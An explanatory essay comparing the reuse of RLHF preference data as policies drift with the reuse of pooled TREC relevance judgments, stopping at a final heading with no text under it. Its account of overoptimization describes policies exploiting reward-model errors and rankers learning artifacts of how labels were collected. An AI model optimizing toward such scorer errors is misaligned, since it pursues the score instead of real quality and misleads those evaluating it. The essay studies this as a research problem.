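# Whether preference datasets stay valid once the policy drifts away from them

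## Preference data, pooled relevance judgments and how the two compare

Developers train chat assistants partly on human choices. An annotator reads a prompt and two or more responses written by language models, then marks the preferred one. A preference dataset is a collection of these prompts, responses and choices. Training on it changes the model, which then writes responses that no annotator has compared. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution over the responses to each prompt. Policy drift is the growing difference between the current policy and the one whose responses the annotators saw. New choices take time and money to collect, while old ones are often free to download, so it matters in practice how long the old ones remain a sound guide.

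Information retrieval (IR), the study of search engines, has faced a related problem for decades. Researchers compare search engines on fixed sets of documents, but human assessors have judged only the documents that past engines found. If a newer engine finds different documents, no one has judged whether they are relevant.

### How preference data train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human choices to train a model in three steps. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), made the procedure widely known.

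For InstructGPT, contractors first wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, which produced a supervised model. The developers then had their models write several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts and asked contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The developers used the pairs from these rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives each response to a prompt a single score. The policy, which started as a copy of the supervised model, then wrote responses to 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored these responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can then collect rankings of the newest policy's responses, train a new reward model and update the policy again. The InstructGPT team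 did this to some extent, but most of its comparisons came from supervised models.

The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average over all pairs of

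loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

A pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to this sum, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same gap adds 2.13. The formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. A raw score therefore has no absolute meaning, and the score of a response unlike the labelled ones is an extrapolation.

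Developers know this, and so they do not let the policy chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is a reference policy (usually the supervised model) and β controls how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from it. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the current one gives more probability to responses that the reference would rarely produce. In common implementations, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score is applied once, at the end of the response, while the penalty is applied at every token (a word or piece of a word). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon,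 Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. Ziegler and colleagues had already warned about "moving too far from the range where r is valid".

The penalty slows the departure from the labelled responses but does not prevent it, and the formula shows why. For a fixed prompt, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is

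π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential function of its score. Suppose β is 0.1, ordinary responses to some prompt score 0, and one unusual response, which the supervised model would write once in 10,000 attempts, scores 1. The multiplier is e^10, about 22,000, and the optimal policy gives the unusual response 69% of the time. Annotators who saw nine samples for that prompt would almost certainly never have met it. Its score of 1 is the reward model's guess, and training has built the policy around that guess.

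The guess may be right. Training aims to produce responses better than any in the dataset, and those would rise in the same way. But the scores matter most where there is the least evidence for them. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed that a reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training data, "precisely where the policy will learn to go". When further training raises the score while true quality stalls or falls, researchers call it overoptimization.

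Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same data without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the formula for the optimal policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

The Z(x) term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss then contains only the probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the reference. Minimizing it raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly.

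Standard DPO does not sample responses from the policy during training, so every label is off-policy, meaning it concerns text from another model or an earlier version of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public datasets. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, they suggested fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO training, so that it resembles the missing model. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) is more pessimistic about reward models trained on public data, arguing that they cannot be expected to perform well on responses from the model being trained if other models wrote the labelled responses.

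### Test collections and pooling

A test collection has three parts: a set of documents, a set of search topics, and relevance judgments that record which documents answer which topic. Researchers can use it to score a new search engine on these topics without collecting more judgments. In the first collections, which grew out of the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s, people judged every document for every topic. This was feasible because, according to *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), early collections held a few hundred to a few thousand documents. The work was still laborious. For the LISA collection in the 1980s, one person's job was to search the printed issues of a journal for relevant items.

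Larger collections rely on pooling, which *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes in detail. Several search systems each return a ranked list of documents for a topic. The organizers merge the top k documents from every list into a pool, where k is the pool depth, and send the pool to assessors. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant. TREC, an annual evaluation workshop that has run since 1992, built most of its collections this way, typically with a depth of 100. For its AQUAINT collection of news stories, 50 runs each contributed their top 55 documents, so the pool for each topic held at most 2,750 of the 1,033,461 documents, or about a quarter of one percent.

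Researchers call a collection reusable if it fairly scores systems that did not contribute to its pool. This requires the relevant documents in the pool to be an unbiased sample of all relevant documents. According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), pooling assumes that all effective systems find much the same relevant documents. This assumption is less likely to hold for systems built on new principles, such as those that match a query to documents by numerical representations of meaning instead of shared words. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) finds the same difficulty in conversational search, where newer systems retrieve a wider range of documents and so leave bigger "holes" in the judgments.

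The effect of a hole on a score is easiest to see with average precision, a standard measure in this literature. Precision at a given rank is the share of documents up to that rank that are relevant. Average precision is the sum of the precision values at the rank of each relevant document, divided by the number of known relevant documents, so a relevant document missing from the list contributes zero. Mean average precision, or MAP, is the mean of average precision over all topics. Suppose that a new system returns five documents, that A, B and D are the only relevant documents in the collection, and that no older system found A.

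| Rank | Document | In truth | In the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | relevant | unjudged, so counted as not relevant |
| 2 | B | relevant | relevant |
| 3 | C | not relevant | not relevant |
| 4 | D | relevant | relevant |
| 5 | E | not relevant | not relevant |

With complete judgments, the precisions at ranks 1, 2 and 4 are 1, 1 and 3/4, and average precision is 2.75/3, or 0.92. The judgments on file include only two of these relevant documents, at ranks 2 and 4, each with a precision of 1/2, so the score is 0.50. An older system that ranks B and D first and misses A has a true score of 0.67 but scores 1.00 with the judgments on file. The two systems are therefore ranked in the wrong order, even though every judgment in the collection is correct.

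Researchers usually want a ranking of systems from a collection, so they need a way to compare two rankings. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of systems on which two rankings agree, subtracts the pairs on which they disagree, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With five systems there are ten pairs, and swapping two neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.8. Tau can stay high even when one system is badly misplaced. If a collection ranks 50 systems correctly except for the best one, which it places 25 ranks too low, only 25 of the 1,225 pairs are wrong and tau is still 0.96. A high tau over mostly old systems is therefore weak evidence that the collection will score the next new one fairly.

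The damage varies with the collection. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) reports an experiment with six families of retrieval systems, in which the researchers counted documents that only one family had found as not relevant. The ranking of systems did not change on the question-answering set NQ. One pair of systems swapped places on FinRAGBench-V, eight pairs on the finance set FiQA and ten on TREC-COVID, where the worst-hit system lost 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute the unchanged ranking on NQ to greater overlap in what the families retrieve. Results from TREC's own collections go back further and are similarly uneven.

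### Three ways a preference dataset loses its use

In the five-document example, the judgments were correct but the ranking was still wrong. Preference data can fail in the same way and in two others, and people tend to conflate all three by calling the data "stale".

The dataset may lose coverage, meaning that it lacks the kinds of response the policy now writes. Ziegler and colleagues noted in 2019 that a reward model's inputs shift greatly when it is trained on samples from the original model and then scores samples from a very different policy. A choice between two short summaries still correctly records which was better, but it may offer little help with a long answer in a format that neither summary used.

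The dataset may instead stop capturing useful distinctions. Its pairs still resemble what the policy writes, but the two responses in each pair differ in ways that no longer matter, because the policy has stopped making the mistakes that separated good from bad. Zhao explains that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a reward model can learn coarse distinctions of format or refusal but not subtle ones about truth. If the two responses are very close, labels become noisy and expensive. A useful pair lies somewhere between, and how different its responses should be changes as the policy improves. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, breaks down reward-model accuracy by how strongly annotators preferred one response. It states, however, that accuracy on clearly distinct pairs matters most for improving the chat model. Losing the fine distinctions may therefore do little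 harm early in training and more later on. Retrieval researchers have met this problem too. For the AQUAINT collection, TREC's organizers reused 50 old topics on which past systems had performed poorly, which is one way to keep a test from becoming too easy.

In both of these cases the old labels stay true. If annotators preferred A to B for good reasons, A is still better than B whatever the policy writes today. But a reward model trained on true labels may not be useful. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that generated the pairs, because a single score per response can rarely reproduce all human choices, and fitting gives more weight to pairs that occur often. A model that takes two responses together and predicts the choice between them avoids this dependence in the ideal case, but with finite data it is also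 more accurate where pairs are plentiful.

The remaining possibility is that the annotators' standards have changed, which can make the labels out of date even if the policy has not drifted. InstructGPT's labellers prioritized helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but the researchers asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A pair in which the more helpful response was also the more harmful one could therefore receive opposite labels at the two stages. In the 2019 experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the instructions for summaries did not tell labellers to penalize copying, and the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues, working on the same kind of Reddit posts a year later, cited a mismatch between what the earlier labellers had rewarded and what the researchers had wanted, and gave their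 own labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. A model trained on the 2019 labels would therefore have learned the wrong standard for the 2020 work. Casper and colleagues add that human preferences also change over time.

Having people relabel the old pairs can distinguish a change of standards from the other two failures. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second round would contradict roughly a quarter of the old labels even if nobody's standards had changed. Only disagreement beyond that level is evidence of change. If the old labels hold up, the dataset needs different pairs, and paying for new labels on the old ones would waste money.

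### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The two fields share some ancestry. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modelling to learning to rank, which earlier researchers had applied to search results using explicit ratings or clicks. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) offer what seems to be the closest published mapping between the fields in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*. They treat the prompt as a query, all possible responses as the corpus, the language model as the retriever that fetches candidates, and the reward model as the reranker that sorts them. They use the analogy to design a better training method, not to study what happens to items that nobody judged. The comparison between pools and preference datasets extends their analysis and is not an established result.

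| Test collection | Preference dataset | How far the likeness goes |
|---|---|---|
| Search topic | Prompt | Close |
| Systems that filled the pool | Policies whose responses annotators compared | Close |
| Judgment on one document | Choice between two responses | Partial: a new response needs a new comparison, even against an old one |
| Unjudged document | Unlabelled response | Same origin, opposite treatment |
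| New search system | Drifted policy | Partial: the policy has trained against the scorer |

Preference datasets and pooled relevance judgments are most alike in how their gaps arise. In both fields, people carefully judged what the systems of the time had selected, and later users applied those judgments to systems that would have selected something else. Nothing in either kind of dataset shows that this has happened.

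Missing judgments have different effects in the two settings. Retrieval evaluation gives an unjudged document zero credit, so the error lowers the new system's score, as in the example where 0.92 became 0.50. A researcher who tunes a system on the collection therefore has an incentive to return documents that assessors have already judged relevant. A reward model instead gives an unlabelled response a predicted score, which may be too high or too low. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce responses with high scores.

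Selection of this kind favours responses that the reward model overrates, even if its errors average zero. Suppose 100 unlabelled responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The top-scoring response is then expected to be overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations. With ten responses the figure is about 1.5, so the expected overestimate grows with the number of responses searched. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chat model that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The team tracked features such as length, emoji and stock phrases like "I feel like..." in both the preference data and the model's output, to keep superficial habits from becoming tied to reward and spreading.

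The error tends to favour the drifted policy, but not always. A reward model may also undervalue a new and better kind of response, just as pooled judgments can undervalue a new and better retrieval system. The policy then learns to avoid such responses, so nobody sees them and the mistake goes unnoticed. Overestimation also occurs outside language-model training. Dietz and colleagues took the systems submitted to a 2024 TREC track and reordered their results with Umbrela, a language-model judge that also served as an evaluator. Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 when judged by Umbrela but between 0.68 and 0.72 when judged by humans. The two evaluations disagreed on 18% of system pairs, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.64 if one ignores ties. The reordering did improve the results by human judgment, but by much less than Umbrela's scores implied. So optimizing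 against the scorer changes the error from undervaluing new systems to overvaluing them, and retrieval long avoided this because its traditional scorer gave no credit for unjudged documents.

The second difference is that a document collection is finite. A judgment of a document still applies when another system returns it, so assessors can fill holes in the judgments permanently. In the experiment with six families of retrieval systems, judging each newcomer's documents on arrival removed all 19 ranking errors. Responses are too numerous for this. Stiennon and colleagues limited their summaries to fewer than 48 tokens, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^220 strings of 47 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to label, and a policy may word its answer differently every time. Retrieval researchers met this difficulty when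 search systems began to write answers. *A Workbench for Autograding Retrieve/Generate Systems* (2024) notes that the rule for unjudged passages stops making sense for generated text. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (2023) recommends storing each judgment with the text it concerns, because generated text has no fixed identifier. A reward model has to generalize from labelled responses to similar ones, which can fail because, as Dietz and colleagues remark, changing a single word can make a relevant response non-relevant.

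On one point preference data have the advantage. A language model computes the probability of every token it writes, so anyone with access to the model can compute how likely it was to produce a given response. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this for importance weighting: they count each old pair more or less heavily according to how much likelier the current policy is to produce it than the old one was. For responses A and B the weight is

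w = [π(A | x) · π(B | x)] / [π₀(A | x) · π₀(B | x)],

where π₀ is now the policy that wrote the labelled pair. An ordinary pool permits nothing of the kind. The top 100 results of a search engine are not a random draw, and a document at rank 101 in every list had no chance of entering the pool, so no weight on the judged documents can stand in for it. Some retrieval researchers have since sampled documents for judgment at random, with known probabilities, to get round this.

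The advantage applies in fewer cases than the formula implies. A language model gives every response some probability, but that probability may be tiny. In the earlier example, the unusual response went from 0.01% to 69%, so its part of the weight would be about 6,900. One labelled instance would count as much as thousands of ordinary ones, and the typical dataset would contain no such instance to weight. The calculation also requires knowing which model wrote each response. Stiennon and colleagues mixed samples from the current policy, the initial policy and other baselines with summaries written by Reddit users, and the human-written summaries have no π₀. For public datasets whose source models are unavailable, π₀, the denominator of the weight, can't be computed for any response.

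## Leave-out tests and fresh judging of old test collections

Retrieval researchers estimate the damage from missing judgments in two main ways. The first, which needs no new judgments, is to rescore a system that helped to fill the pool as if it had not contributed, and see how far its score falls. The second is to run newer systems on an old collection and pay people to judge the documents those systems return. Researchers using these methods have found almost no problems in some collections and serious faults in others.

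### Pretending that a system never took part

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, introduced the cheap method, which researchers now call the leave-out-uniques test. It works on runs, a run being the ranked lists that one system returns for all the topics. For each run in the pool:

1. Score the run with the official judgments.
2. Find the relevant documents that no other run contributed to the pool.
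3. Delete them from the judgments, so that they count as not relevant, just as they would if the run had never existed.
4. Score the run again and record the percentage loss.

The average loss over all the runs estimates how much a new system's score would suffer because the system did not contribute to the pool. In the five-document example above, suppose the new system had contributed and was the only one to find document A. Deleting A lowers the system's score from 0.92 to 0.50, a loss of 45%.

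Losses on real collections are usually far smaller. Zobel found average losses of 2.2% for TREC-3 and 0.5% for TREC-5, according to Soboroff's *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment* (2010). These figures may understate the loss, because research groups often submit several near-identical runs, and a document that appears in two of them is not unique to either. Later researchers therefore removed every document that only one group had found. Buckley and colleagues report that the average loss under this stricter test was 0.8% for the main TREC-8 collection of 1999 and 1.1% for a TREC-9 web collection. Changing the assessors or the topics moves scores by about as much, so TREC's organizers considered these collections reusable.

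The collections for cross-language search, where queries and documents are in different languages, did worse. The average loss was 6.3% for the TREC-8 collection and 8.0% for the 2001 collection, which used Arabic documents. Soboroff reports that 9 of the 28 runs on the 2001 collection lost more than 10%, and that on 7 of its 25 topics a single group had found more than half of the relevant documents. The organizers mainly blamed the small number of groups (ten) and the variety of their methods. But only nine groups took part the next year, and only one run lost more than 5%, so the small number of groups can't be the whole explanation. Search systems for Arabic had also matured in the meantime.

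The judgments can be incomplete even when the loss is small. Zobel concluded that the relative performance of systems looked reliable, but that many relevant documents had probably never been found. A collection can miss many relevant documents and still rank systems correctly if those documents would have helped every system about equally. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* makes a related distinction by counting both the unjudged documents a left-out team would bring and how many of them are relevant, since the team loses deserved credit only for the relevant ones.

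The test can also fail to detect gaps in the pool, because the system it treats as a newcomer contributed to that pool. If all the pooled systems work alike, they return much the same documents, so hardly any relevant document is unique to one system, and the loss is close to zero however many relevant documents the pool has missed.

### The run that exposed AQUAINT

The design of AQUAINT, the 2005 news collection, looked safe. Its runs were more varied than usual, and some involved people in the search. Its pools were shallower than usual, but simulations with depth-50 pools on older collections had shown little harm.

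One of the runs, sab05ror1, came from Chris Buckley's company, Sabir Research. AQUAINT reused topics that already had judgments on an earlier set of about 528,000 documents, known as Disks 4&5. For each topic, Sabir's software took the 250 terms that occurred most often in the old relevant documents and tuned their weights to rank the old documents as well as possible. The resulting queries had a MAP of 0.90 on Disks 4&5 and 0.27 on AQUAINT, where the median of the pooled runs was slightly lower.

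The run, sab05ror1, put 2,750 documents into the pools, 55 for each of 50 topics. About 405 of them were relevant documents that no other group had found, a higher ratio than any earlier run had reached in TREC's main collections. Runs with many unique finds had usually been among the best, often because a person had filtered the results, but sab05ror1 was an average run and nobody had looked at its output. When Buckley and colleagues deleted its unique documents, its score fell by 23%. The next largest loss was 12%, for the best run in the pool, and all the others lost 8% or less. The average loss over the whole collection was 3.2%, which alone would have caused little alarm. If Sabir had not taken part, the leave-out test would have shown even smaller losses, and the next researcher to try a similar method would have received an unfairly low score without knowing why.

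To find out what kind of document the pool had missed, Buckley and colleagues measured how often the words of a topic's title occur in a set of documents C:

titlestat = (1/n) · Σₜ |Cₜ| / min(|C|, dfₜ).

The sum runs over the n title words, Cₜ is the subset of C that contains the word t, and dfₜ is the number of documents in the whole collection that contain t. The minimum keeps very rare words from lowering the value too much. A value of 1 means that every document contains every title word. The value was 0.588 for the relevant documents on Disks 4&5 and 0.719 for those in AQUAINT, with an increase on 48 of the 50 topics. The two sets had different assessors and slightly different kinds of document, but neither difference seemed likely to produce such a consistent shift. The documents that sab05ror1 retrieved had a value of 0.388, against an average of 0.600 for the other runs, and its unique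 relevant documents had a value of 0.530. So there were relevant documents with fewer title words that 49 other runs had not brought into the pool.

The cause was the size of the corpus. Most search systems sensibly rank documents that contain the title words first. If 40 documents contain all of those words, a pool of depth 55 has room for 15 other documents from each system. If the corpus doubles, about 80 documents contain them all, and these may fill all 55 places. On AQUAINT, the runs were still returning mostly title-word documents at rank 55, and a document at that rank still had a fairly high chance of being relevant. On Disks 4&5, both the share of title-word documents and the chance of relevance had dropped well before rank 55. A depth that was safe for one corpus is therefore too shallow for a larger one. Choosing topics with few relevant documents may not solve the problem, since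 the shift towards title words was unrelated to how many relevant documents a topic had.

Buckley and colleagues suspected the same fault in two much larger web collections, which TREC's terabyte track built in 2004 and 2005.

| Collection | Documents | Share of judged documents that were relevant | Average loss in the leave-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 main | 528,155 | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| TREC-8 small web | 250,000 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
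| AQUAINT | 1,033,461 | 17.4% | 3.2% |
| Terabyte 2004 | 25 million | 18.3% | 9.6% |
| Terabyte 2005 | 25 million | 23.0% | 3.9% |

The 2005 terabyte collection does only slightly worse than AQUAINT in the leave-out test. But the track required every group to submit a run that used only the title as its query, and the runs were very similar. Even at rank 1,000, well past the pool depth of 85 or 100, the title-word measure was about 0.68. If the pool was biased, every run in it shared the bias, so the leave-out test would miss it. Buckley and colleagues admitted that their evidence was circumstantial, because the collection had no run like sab05ror1 to confirm it. They also found that a high title-word figure is weak evidence of bias on its own. The TREC-8 small web collection had a value of 0.850, so they built a run for it in the manner of sab05ror1 and had an assessor judge the top 15 new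 documents for each topic. The assessor found less than one new relevant document per topic.

They did not think the bias invalidated past research. Systems in the pool could still be compared with one another, and a new method that beat them had done so in spite of the bias. But the bias can make a good new method seem to bring no improvement, and its inventors may then drop it.

### Twenty-year-old judgments and neural systems

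Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, used fresh judging to test the main TREC-8 collection, whose judgments dated from 1999. They ran five new systems on it, two using BM25, a standard formula for scoring shared words, and three using transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. They pooled the top 50 documents from these runs and from 52 old runs that had never contributed to the original pool, and TREC assessors judged the documents that had not been judged before.

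The assessors judged 3,842 documents and found 158 (4%) relevant. They found none for 18 of the 50 topics. Voorhees and colleagues then ranked all 134 runs with the old judgments and again with the enlarged set. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.9933 for MAP and 0.9991 for precision in the first ten results. The 134 runs form 8,911 pairs, of which about 30 changed order under MAP. No run had found more than 23 of the new relevant documents, less than one for every two topics. Rankings on single topics could change more. On topic 432, where assessors added four relevant documents to the known 28, one neural run rose 53 places, although its score on that topic was still only 0.019.

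Voorhees and colleagues credit the way TREC built the collection. Its pools took the top 100 documents from each of 71 varied runs, including some effective manual runs, in which people helped with the search, and assessors made 86,830 judgments. The topics were also narrow enough that few had very many relevant documents. They admit that a future system, which they call "magical", might still be scored unfairly, but they think this unlikely because it would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones on many topics.

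The new systems may not have been a hard enough test. All three neural systems were trained on a different dataset. The two that searched the whole collection in their own way scored below plain BM25. The third did better, but it only reordered documents that BM25 had already found. Voorhees and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but argue that better-adapted systems would probably not have changed the result.

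They also tested how much the manual runs had mattered. They deleted the 1,131 relevant documents that only manual runs had found, then pooled the results of the new systems and the remaining old ones to see how many of those documents the pool would recover. It recovered fewer than 100, and one neural system accounted for 50 of those. Without human searchers in 1999, the collection would have lacked about a fifth of its known relevant documents, and neural systems would not have made up the loss. Tau was still 0.98 for MAP, because the automatic runs had not retrieved the lost documents, the manual runs were good enough to rank at the top without them, and only three runs were neural, too few to change tau much.

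This collection held up better after twenty years than TREC-COVID did after a few weeks. TREC built TREC-COVID in a hurry in 2020, using shallow pools and adding judgments in rounds. In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees scored the first round's runs with that round's roughly 8,500 judgments, then scored them again after the second round had brought the total to about 20,000. Tau between the two rankings was 0.95 both for MAP and for precision in the first five results, but one run moved 33 places when ranked by precision.

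### When the pool is shallow or holds only one kind of system

Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about neural systems. They used the 2019 collections of TREC's Deep Learning track, to which both neural and traditional systems had contributed their top ten documents. To simulate a track with only traditional systems, they drew about half of the traditional runs at random, built a depth-10 pool from those alone, and used it to rank all the remaining systems. They did this ten times, keeping each group's runs together, and then repeated the procedure with neural runs. The table gives the average tau between these rankings and the official ones. The scores are nDCG@10, a measure between 0 and 1 that is higher when a system puts the most relevant documents near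 the top of its first ten results.

| Task | Pool built from | Ranking of traditional systems | Ranking of neural systems | Ranking of all systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Traditional runs | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Documents | Neural runs | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Passages | Traditional runs | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Passages | Neural runs | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

When systems were scored only by the rank of the first relevant result, pools of traditional runs were useless for ranking neural systems, with a tau of −0.12 for documents and 0.00 for passages. This is partly due to a lack of data, since each task had only 11 traditional runs. A traditional pool therefore drew on five or six runs, while a neural pool drew on about 13. By the same measure, traditional pools were worse than neural ones even at ranking other traditional systems. Yilmaz and colleagues say that more, and more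 varied, runs might have given better results. But for nDCG@10, the same traditional pools ranked unseen traditional systems fairly well and neural ones worse, and small pools alone don't easily explain that gap.

A year later, several of the same researchers declared these 2019 collections reusable in *TREC Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021). They could not use the ordinary leave-out test because the track had also used HiCAL, software that learns from the judgments so far and proposes the document most likely to be relevant as the next one to judge. HiCAL may find a team's unique documents even after they are removed from the pool. So the researchers removed each of 11 teams in turn and simulated the rest of the process ten times, then ran another ten simulations with the full set of runs. Over these 120 trials on the document task, most runs kept a single dominant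 rank, and those that moved did not move far. Ranks varied even less on the passage task.

The two findings are compatible because the studies removed different things. Craswell and colleagues removed one team from a mixed field, so other teams with similar methods still covered its kind of document. Yilmaz and colleagues removed a whole kind of system. The first result therefore applies to a new system that resembles one in the pool, and the second to a truly new method. The simulation with HiCAL also counted every unjudged document as not relevant, so it could find only relevant documents that had already been judged. Voorhees judged these collections "fair, probably (?) reusable".

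### Too many relevant documents

The same track's 2021 collection failed outright. The organizers had enlarged the set of passages almost 16-fold, to 138 million, and the set of documents almost fourfold, while the budget for assessors stayed about the same. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) explain in *Too many Relevants* that most topics had so many relevant documents that the assessors ran out of budget before finding an adequate sample. Measures that depend on the total number of relevant documents became unreliable even for the systems that had contributed to the collection. Measures based only on the first few results did not help either, because a perfect score was easy to get on many topics. The usual quality checks also failed, because they compare systems' scores.

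*Overview of the TREC 2021 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a side effect that is closer to the problems seen with reward models. The track's training labels came from the smaller, earlier corpus, so every positive example was an old document. A random ranking would have about 22% old documents in its top ten. Old documents were more often relevant to these queries, so a higher share was to be expected, but for some systems it reached 72%. These systems had apparently learned from the way the labels were collected to favor documents for being old. The old labels had the same bias, so the systems did very well when scored with them, but they were not the best according to the new human judgments. Tau between the two evaluations was 0.43, and it rose to 0.56 when the organizers counted only old documents.

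*Overview of the TREC 2022 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that assessors that year judged only passages, which doubled the passage budget, and judged only one passage from each cluster of near-duplicates. The queries were new and had played no part in building the corpus. The organizers kept a query only if assessors had judged at least 150 passages for it, had found at least four relevant ones, and had found fewer than 40% of the judged passages relevant. Of 229 candidate queries, 76 made it into the final set. The organizers were more confident in the resulting collection, but it tests systems only on queries with a limited number of good answers. A collection can still be stable when some topics exceed the 40% limit. Voorhees notes that almost three-quarters of the judged documents were relevant for some TREC-COVID topics, and the finished collection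 still passed stability tests. For some topics, assessors had judged about 1% of the corpus, which is a very large share, and most of the runs were good.

So the age of the judgments explains little of the difference between these verdicts. TREC-8 had deep pools, a modest corpus, varied systems, human searchers and topics with limited numbers of relevant documents. AQUAINT also had varied systems, but its pools were too shallow for its size. The terabyte collections had deeper pools, but their systems varied little and the corpus was huge. In 2021, there were too many relevant passages for the judging budget.

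Voorhees writes that the goal is an unbiased set of relevant documents, not the largest one. In 2017 another TREC track chose documents for judgment one at a time, favouring runs that had already supplied relevant ones. Voorhees simulated this method with a small number of judgments and found that it could be unfair even to the systems involved. On one topic with 324 relevant documents, a single run had 98 of them in its top 100, and about a third of the relevant documents in the judged set came from that run.

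### New judges for a 2019 collection

All of these studies look for documents that nobody judged. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, instead had people rejudge passages from the 2019 Deep Learning passage collection, which had become a standard benchmark. Eight retrieval researchers worked in pairs, so that each of the 43 queries had two new annotators. They judged every passage originally rated at least somewhat relevant and a sample of the others.

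The new annotators often disagreed with the old ones. On the four-grade scale, overlap between judgments was 0.15, against 0.30 to 0.49 in three earlier studies that used two grades. The queries were short and came with no explanation of what the user wanted, so one like "dog day afternoon meaning" could refer to a phrase or a film. Despite the disagreement, tau between the old and new rankings of systems was 0.88 to 0.90, about the same as in a well-known study of news collections from the 1990s. Individual disagreements mostly cancel out over many queries.

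Differences between the old and new judgments cancelled out less well for the newest systems. Results changed the most for large language models used as rankers and smaller models trained to imitate them. A ranker built on GPT-4o did significantly worse under the new judgments when it reordered BM25's results, while RankZephyr often did better. Parry and colleagues suspect gradual overfitting. Researchers choose training methods and teacher models that do well on this benchmark, so later systems may learn its assessors' particular idea of relevance without training on the test itself. The evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it, because rankers' sensitivity to input order could also explain some of the changes.

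Parry and colleagues also treated the annotators like search systems. They sorted the passages by the new grades and scored this ranking with the 2019 judgments. The ranking based on the average of two annotators' grades scored about 0.81 in nDCG@10. The best existing systems score 0.78 to 0.80, so the collection can no longer meaningfully separate them from human judges. A system that scored well above 0.81 would agree with the original assessors more than other competent people do, which might not make it a better search engine. People still did much better at getting all the relevant passages into the first 100 results, though they had the advantage of ranking only passages already in the judged set. Parry and colleagues conclude that test collections can expire. If so, this one is expiring because the best systems now match its labels about as well as new annotators do, even though those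 labels still rank most systems much as new ones would.

### What this suggests for preference data from one model

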